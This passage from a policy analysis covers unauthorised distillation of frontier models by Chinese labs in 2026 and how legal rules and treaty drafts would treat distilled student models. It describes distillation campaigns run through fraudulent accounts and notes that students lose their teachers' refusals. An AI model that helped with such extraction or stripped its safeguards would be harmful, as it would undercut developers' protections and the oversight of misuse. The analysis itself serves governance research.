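Outsiders can't put real numbers into these formulas because companies publish little about their internal use of AI. Toner told senators that frontier companies increasingly automate their own work with their own models, some of them unreleased. Toner is the lead author of *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on automated AI research. Toner wants the companies to disclose how much of their work they have automated this way, so that a feedback loop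 can't start in secret. If the disclosures separated small models from large ones, they would also show how much distillation contributes.

### The 2026 reports of unauthorised distillation

The second route is through competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their models on its outputs without permission. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October review by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, includes the June accusation.

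| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP cautions that these are the accuser's own counts, which nobody has independently verified.

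Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling the model behind ChatGPT, as Wright (2026) recounts in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*. In 2026 OpenAI repeated its concerns in a letter to a US House committee, and Google published a threat report. According to Toner, all three American companies concluded that Chinese firms had broken their terms of service by using outputs to train competing models.

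*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

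Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts instead of copying Claude's. Judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one, so the student could in principle become better than Claude at the task. This is still distillation in the broad sense, because the grades are a model's outputs, but the argument that a student only learns to match its teacher doesn't apply.

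A follower can also track the leader closely. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower that switches this quickly can distill from a better model almost as soon as the leader's customers can use it.

### How much the copying helped

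Anthropic says the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The US official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

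Toner's testimony is closer to the second view. Toner doubts that distillation is the main factor and explains that it can't steal an entire model. Developers use it within a longer training process, mostly to produce training data, which lets them speed up or skip some phases. Toner also says that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that ideas leak from American labs in other ways, such as through hacking and employees who change jobs.

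The volume of text doesn't settle the question. At 5,000 tokens each, about the average length of DeepSeek's R1 samples, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 65 billion tokens. That is 0.2% of the 32 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Flash, too little to supply most of a model's general knowledge. But it is about 15 times what DeepSeek used to teach its R1 students to reason, and it could be plenty for agent work and coding, which most of the reported campaigns targeted.

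Published research shows the practice on a much smaller scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

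These papers establish that Chinese developers use American outputs, but neither the papers nor benchmark scores can show how much worse the best Chinese models would be without those outputs. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 points that November. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163. SCSP says the scores don't establish why the gap narrowed, since they can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

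Both sides have reasons to favour their own account. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and in its report it points to distillation to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls useless. People close to Chinese developers would naturally prefer to credit their engineers. On the public evidence, copying probably helped with specific skills such as coding, but the claim that it is the main reason the gap narrowed remains unsupported. If American companies cut off access to their models and the gap then widened, that would be much better evidence for the claim.

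The borrowing is also mutual. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

### When a follower reaches the frontier

Catching up is transfer under the definitions in the first section, however large the follower is and however close it gets. If Kimi K3 gained five points on that index, it would only match the frontier at 163, and any gain beyond that would be growth.

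A simple model with invented numbers shows what copying contributes to that next point. Let *g* be the gap between leader and follower, *v* the leader's speed, *h* the speed of the follower's own research, and *c* the rate at which copying closes the remaining gap:

d*g*/d*t* = *v* − *h* − *c* · *g*

Suppose the leader gains 12 index points a year, the follower gains 6 from its own research, and *c* is 1 per year. The gap settles at (12 − 6)/1 = 6 points, or half a year of the leader's progress. Without copying, the gap would widen by 6 points every year. The follower doesn't take the lead in either case, so its copying doesn't move the frontier.

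If the leader pauses, the follower closes the 6-point gap in about eight months with copying, or in a year without it. It then passes the leader and keeps improving by 6 points a year. This improvement advances the frontier, and copying makes it start about four months earlier. A follower with no research of its own (*h* = 0) would keep getting closer to the paused leader but never pass it.

So copying affects how soon a follower catches up, but the follower needs its own research to go further. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capability, based on its own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States. They think distillation deserves particular attention among the sources of derived capability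 because its effect is plausibly significant and it looks relatively fixable. They also think unauthorised distillation would be a bigger problem during a pause than during a race.

The model leaves out the leader's reaction, which could speed up or slow progress. A company with a rival close behind may hurry its next model. But if rivals can copy a new ability within months, being first earns less, and investors may put up less money for the next advance. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could also stifle original work among followers and leave them dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

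The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a post that Willison quotes, proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. "By definition", Howard argued, the frontier would then not advance. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he aimed the argument at Anthropic, which does. However, a lab in second place could use the best model in its research to build a better one, which would advance the frontier before the rule applied to the new leader.

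Howard's argument works better for plain copying, but serious competitors go on to train the copied model further. Kaplan's figures show how much reinforcement learning can improve a model after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. A follower that gets its starting ability cheaply can spend more of its budget on reinforcement learning.

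Catching up through distillation is therefore copying rather than growth, but it can be the first step toward growth. A company that distills a small model to answer letters will probably stop there. But a competitor that distills the leading model into its next flagship, then improves it with reinforcement learning, does so to surpass the leader.

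## How a legal rule could separate copying from growth

The company that distils a small model to answer letters and the competitor that uses distillation to build a new flagship both train one model on another's outputs. A rule that treats them differently needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its training that decides whether the rule applies. The trigger in *A Narrow Path* is very broad, covering any case where one AI improves another. Lawmakers and campaigners have drafted rules with narrower triggers, based on which model the student learned from, how much computation was used to train the student, what it can do, or how it compares with a model that has already passed a safety assessment.

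Each of these rules draws a line, and we can check which side four student models would fall on: DistilBERT, Alpaca, DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student, and a hypothetical small copy of one of today's best models. Nobody wrote the rules as exemptions for distillation, and the state laws among them don't ban any method of training.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a compute cost of over $100 million. A model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model also qualified if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

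Before releasing either kind, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon killing or seriously injuring 100 people. The protocol also had to include tests of whether the model could help create another frontier model in a way that raised this risk. The act therefore required developers to test for AI that improves AI but did not ban it.

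It defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. That definition would work fairly well in an exemption. Because it requires the student to be smaller than the teacher, it excludes the case that worries Miotti most, in which an old model helps to train a bigger successor. The word "supervised" probably excludes using a teacher to grade a student's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, and may also exclude on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own text.

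The RAISE Act used the same definition to impose duties, so gaps in the definition instead let developers avoid those duties. A developer could do so by using Claude as a grader or by making the student as large as the teacher, as long as the student stayed below the ordinary threshold.

The $5 million threshold was also high for this kind of training. If an H100 processor costs $2.50 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the estimate in the next part, fine-tuning R1's 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $4,400. The clause could have covered a student that did most of its pretraining on a teacher's outputs, but it would have excluded nearly every student fine-tuned on answers or reasoning traces.

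The duties applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. A start-up that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have made a frontier model under the act but would have had none of the duties.

New York has since dropped the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the article that contained the definition. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and does not mention distillation.

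A piece in the National Law Review and Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* still include distilled models in the definition, as the repealed text did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* covers the amended version and notes that New York and California now use the same compute threshold.

California's law is SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both states count the computation used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. A student that learns only from a teacher's text isn't a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's computation shouldn't count towards the student's total. But some students contain layers copied from the teacher, as DistilBERT does from BERT. If the teacher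 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a student made this way could plausibly count as a modification, and all of the teacher's computation would then count towards its total, though the laws' wording doesn't settle this.

Many teacher models may also fall below the threshold, including, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026. New York's old clause would not have covered models distilled from them, because it required the teacher to be above the threshold.

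California's legislators foresaw part of this problem when they included in SB 53 a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. By the start of 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. An exemption for distillation ought to meet the same standards.

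Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026, H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act, deal with unauthorised distillation. They apply based on who does the copying, so they don't help to separate copying from growth. They don't cover a lab that distils its own models, even if the student models help it to advance the frontier.

### Counting the student's computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced two drafts of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. One appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both use the same limits:

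- **Up to 10²² FLOP.** Developers may train without reporting it.
- **Above 10²² FLOP.** Governments must report the run in advance and give inspectors the training code and supervised access to the data.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP.** No further training of a finished model may exceed this. The limit covers all training of models that existed before the agreement.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP.** No training run of any kind may exceed this.

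Both drafts define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. For a student, this covers its own training but not the teacher's earlier training or the computation the teacher uses to write answers.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training R1's 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over its 4.3 billion tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹), or about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek made two or three passes. For Alpaca and DistilBERT, it is easier to set an upper limit on compute by assuming their processors always ran at their top speeds of 312 trillion FLOP per second for an A100 and 125 trillion for a V100.

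| Student | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Share of the 10²² reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 A100s for 3 hours | at most 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3% |
| DistilBERT | 8 V100s for 90 hours | at most 3 × 10²⁰ | 3% |
| R1's 32B student | 4.3 billion tokens, two or three passes | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 17–25% |
| R1's 70B student | 4.3 billion tokens, two or three passes | 3.6–5.4 × 10²¹ | 36–54% |
| Hypothetical 30B copy of a current frontier model | 65 billion tokens, one pass | 1.2 × 10²² | 117% |

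None of the existing student models reaches the reporting threshold. The hypothetical copy crosses it only because it trains on 65 billion tokens, the earlier estimate for MiniMax's exchanges with Claude. A student of that size could train on 56 billion tokens, 13 times as many as DeepSeek used, before anyone had to report the run.

Inspectors would have trouble finding smaller runs even if the drafts covered them. Both drafts let people keep up to 16 H100s, worth around $500,000, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days at half its top speed, using low-precision arithmetic. At that rate it could train R1's 32-billion-parameter student in less than two days.

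Most compression distillation into an existing base model would therefore need no exemption under these drafts. But Epoch AI estimates that pretraining the base model of R1's 14-billion-parameter student took more compute than the absolute limit, so developers would have to keep using existing base models instead of training new ones. The best available teachers would also be older models. This would cap what students could learn by copying, though the cap would be higher the later governments signed the agreement.

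In one real case, the reporting line falls between copying and further improvement. If the Qwen team used H100s at 40% of top speed for the comparison described earlier, the 8-billion-parameter student's on-policy distillation took about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the alternative, reinforcement learning, took about 2.6 × 10²². Only the reinforcement learning would have needed a report. This result depends on the size of the model and the length of training, and a short or efficient enough reinforcement learning run would also fall below the line.

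The European Union's AI Act and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, by contrast, also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. This makes little difference for R1's 32-billion-parameter student, because R1 needs only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 4.3 billion tokens, plus whatever it used on answers that DeepSeek discarded. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter student with a 400-billion-parameter teacher, the official total is more than 17 times as high as for the student's training alone if the teacher's probabilities count as synthetic data, though the student's abilities are the same under either count.

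### Why MIRI would also restrict research

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the run. At Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year, the same drop would take about two and a half years.

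To keep the same control over abilities, governments would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by two-thirds each year, until they were monitoring ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They conclude that an agreement has to limit research into better methods as well as the size of training runs.

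The two drafts set that limit in different places. The If Anyone Builds It draft restricts improvements to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities "or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Its list of methods includes data generation and post-training. A better way to distil would make models more efficient to use, so research on it would fall under this clause even if it never raised frontier capabilities. The draft also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware.

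Scher and colleagues' version is narrower. It covers improvements in training general-purpose systems only if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop such systems. It also explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Research on a better letter-answering student would be legal, but the rule might prohibit a technique that cut the computation needed to train small general-purpose models by a factor of 100.

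Neither clause would obviously stop a company from using a well-known distillation method. That is a sensible line between copying and growth, because applying a known method to an existing teacher model adds no new knowledge about how to build AI. But engineers often adjust their methods as they go, and a small adjustment that saves computation could count as restricted research under the broader draft.

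Scher and colleagues' draft has a list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP, and distillation could be added to it. Both drafts also allow exemptions for activities that officials judge safe, which could cover larger distillation runs without any change to the drafts. In the paper's draft, the agreement's technical body grants these exemptions, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The book's draft requires approval from two-thirds of an executive council.

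### What the model can do

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, defines its target by ability. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, superintelligence includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban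 artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Cappelletti describes the definition as covering systems that *exceed* human cognitive ability, whereas the sponsors wrote "match or exceed" in their summary. A system that only matches people in many fields would be superintelligent under the summary's wording, so the difference could decide whether today's best models, and good copies of them, are legal.

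The definition does not depend on where an ability came from. DistilBERT and Alpaca fall far short of it. R1's 32-billion-parameter student is very good at competition mathematics but much weaker at science, so it would probably not qualify across "a broad range". Whether a small copy of a current frontier model qualifies depends on how much of the teacher's breadth it keeps.

The wording about easy modification helps in judging students, because a model's scores at release can understate what it can do after a little more training. For instance, Vergara-Browne and colleagues' very short programs brought out most of a pretrained model's ability at grade-school maths. A developer could also stop just before a last round of reinforcement learning and leave that step to the customer. The summary has no threshold for how little a modification must cost, or how quick it must be, to count as easy,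 so it is unclear whether that last round would qualify.

The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. One of the more promising ways to remove them is Lee and colleagues' method, which combines suppression with distillation. A separate ban on AI-trained AI could outlaw this method if the ban had no exemption.

A rule that limits ability doesn't really separate copying from growth, because it allows both below the limit and neither above it. It answers the objection about dangerous copies better than a rule about the frontier would, because a copy of a forbidden system is also forbidden. But a lab could keep advancing the frontier until it reached the limit, and it might learn only after training that it had crossed the limit.

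### Comparing the copy with an approved original

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has something close to an exemption for copies. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The chapter normally requires developers to bring in independent outside evaluators, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

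The reference model generally needs to have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three tests for the risk in question:

1. The developer can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
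3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

Distilling the new model from an assessed reference model is an obvious way to meet these tests, though the code does not require it. Google could compare a new Flash model with the Pro model it was distilled from. A company that trained on Claude's answers without permission would fail before reaching the tests, because it can't examine Claude's design or safeguards.

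The second test also gives a simple check for growth. Let *t* be the teacher's score, with *s′* and *F* again standing for the student's score and the best existing one. The teacher is an existing system, so *t* ≤ *F*. If the student passes, then

*s′* ≤ *t* ≤ *F*

and it has not advanced the frontier on that benchmark. The check is stricter than it needs to be, because a student of a weak teacher can beat the teacher and still be far behind the best model. That is a reasonable price for a check that doesn't require anyone to know *F*, which may belong to an unreleased model at another company.

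This test's reliability depends on which benchmarks the developer uses. A developer who tested R1's 70-billion-parameter student only on cyberattack prompts would have concluded that it was safer than R1, though other prompts showed the reverse. The third test has a similar weakness because it concerns known differences, and a developer who searches less thoroughly will find fewer.

The four kinds of rule would treat the four students like this:

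| Rule | DistilBERT | Alpaca | R1's 32B student | Small copy of a current frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's repealed clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, because R1 was below 10²⁶ | Covered if the teacher is above 10²⁶ and $100 million, and the student above $5 million |
| New York and California today | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if its own total is above 10²⁶ |
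| MIRI's drafts | No report | No report | No report | Report above 10²²; banned above 10²³ or 10²⁴ |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on its breadth and on "match" or "exceed" |
| EU Code of Practice | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, because it is below 10²⁵ | If covered, lighter duties when it passes the tests |

None of these rules covers the three older student models, though *A Narrow Path*'s condition, read literally, would cover all three. An exemption would matter mainly for copies of the newest models.

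### What an exemption would need

An exemption could combine parts of several of these rules. It might let a developer train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs if the larger model has passed a safety assessment and the developer retests the smaller model's safeguards, does no reinforcement learning after distillation, and can prove where the training data came from. Each condition would help but fails in some cases.

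If the teacher must have been assessed, a copy can spread only abilities that somebody has examined. But assessors of a closed model normally consider the company's filters, monitoring and power to close accounts. An open-weight student has none of these protections, so the teacher's result doesn't apply to it. The exemption would have to cover only students that stay behind the same protections, or the assessors would have to test the teacher without them.

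If a teacher model is unreleased, outsiders can't tell whether a strong student copied its abilities or gained new ones. A government agency could test the teacher confidentially. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be a step toward such testing. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Tracking would not stop any training, but regulators need such measurements to judge whether a student has exceeded every existing system.

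The student's safeguards need retesting because students often lose some of their teachers' refusals. For a closed student, ordinary safety tests in several languages would catch much of the loss. For an open-weight student, those tests are a poor guide to misuse, and the better test is the one Thinking Machines Lab ran on versions of Inkling trained to comply with harmful requests. Such testing could easily cost more than the $4,400 of computation that went into R1's 32-billion-parameter student. A university group would need either public help with the tests or an exemption below a certain size.

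The condition against further reinforcement learning addresses growth most directly, because reinforcement learning can make a student more capable than its teacher. But developers can combine it with distillation in a single training step, and can use a teacher's grades as the reward. The condition also binds only the original developer. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can continue the training.

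Even a simple distillation can include information that didn't come from the teacher. DeepSeek added some when it discarded wrong answers before training the R1 students. A condition that forbade this would exclude those students, although they are clear cases of transfer. A looser condition might allow a lab to generate millions of attempts, keep only the rare successes and train a student that beats the teacher.

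A limit on results would avoid some of this trouble by letting the developer use reinforcement learning as long as the student scored no higher than the teacher. This limit would have allowed the reinforcement learning used on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, which still scored well below even the smaller of its two teachers on AIME 2024 afterward. Developers save checkpoints during training, and they could test each one and stop when the student caught up with the teacher. MIRI's drafts already let inspectors ask for checkpoints of reported runs. The limit would still depend on tests that cover the abilities that matter, including those nobody thought to test in the teacher.

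Proof of origin is the hardest condition for an outsider to enforce. Ordinary text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it, and developers may mix the outputs of several teacher models with human writing. Reading the training data may not reveal what a student model learned from it either, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with their letter-counting student.

Inspectors with access to the teacher could do better by computing the probability the teacher assigns to each answer and rejecting data it was very unlikely to have generated. They could also rerun a sample of the training to confirm that the declared data produces the declared student. Scher and colleagues include rerunning declared workloads among their verification methods, though they intend it for monitored computing facilities. The system would not cover a developer with 16 H100s in an office, or a company that trained on a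 foreign rival's outputs without access to the rival's parameters.

California's standards favour conditions that a developer can check before training starts, such as the identity of the teacher, the relative sizes of the two models and the planned amount of computation. The student's abilities and safeguards cannot be checked that early, so an exemption would probably need two stages, with provisional permission before training and final permission after testing.

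The letter-answering company would easily pass both stages. The competitor building a flagship would fail the first if its student was as large as the teacher, or if it planned enough reinforcement learning for the student to overtake the teacher. Labs in between could pass the first stage and fail the second. If tests at checkpoints didn't detect when a student overtook its teacher, the regulator would discover the growth only once the more capable model existed.
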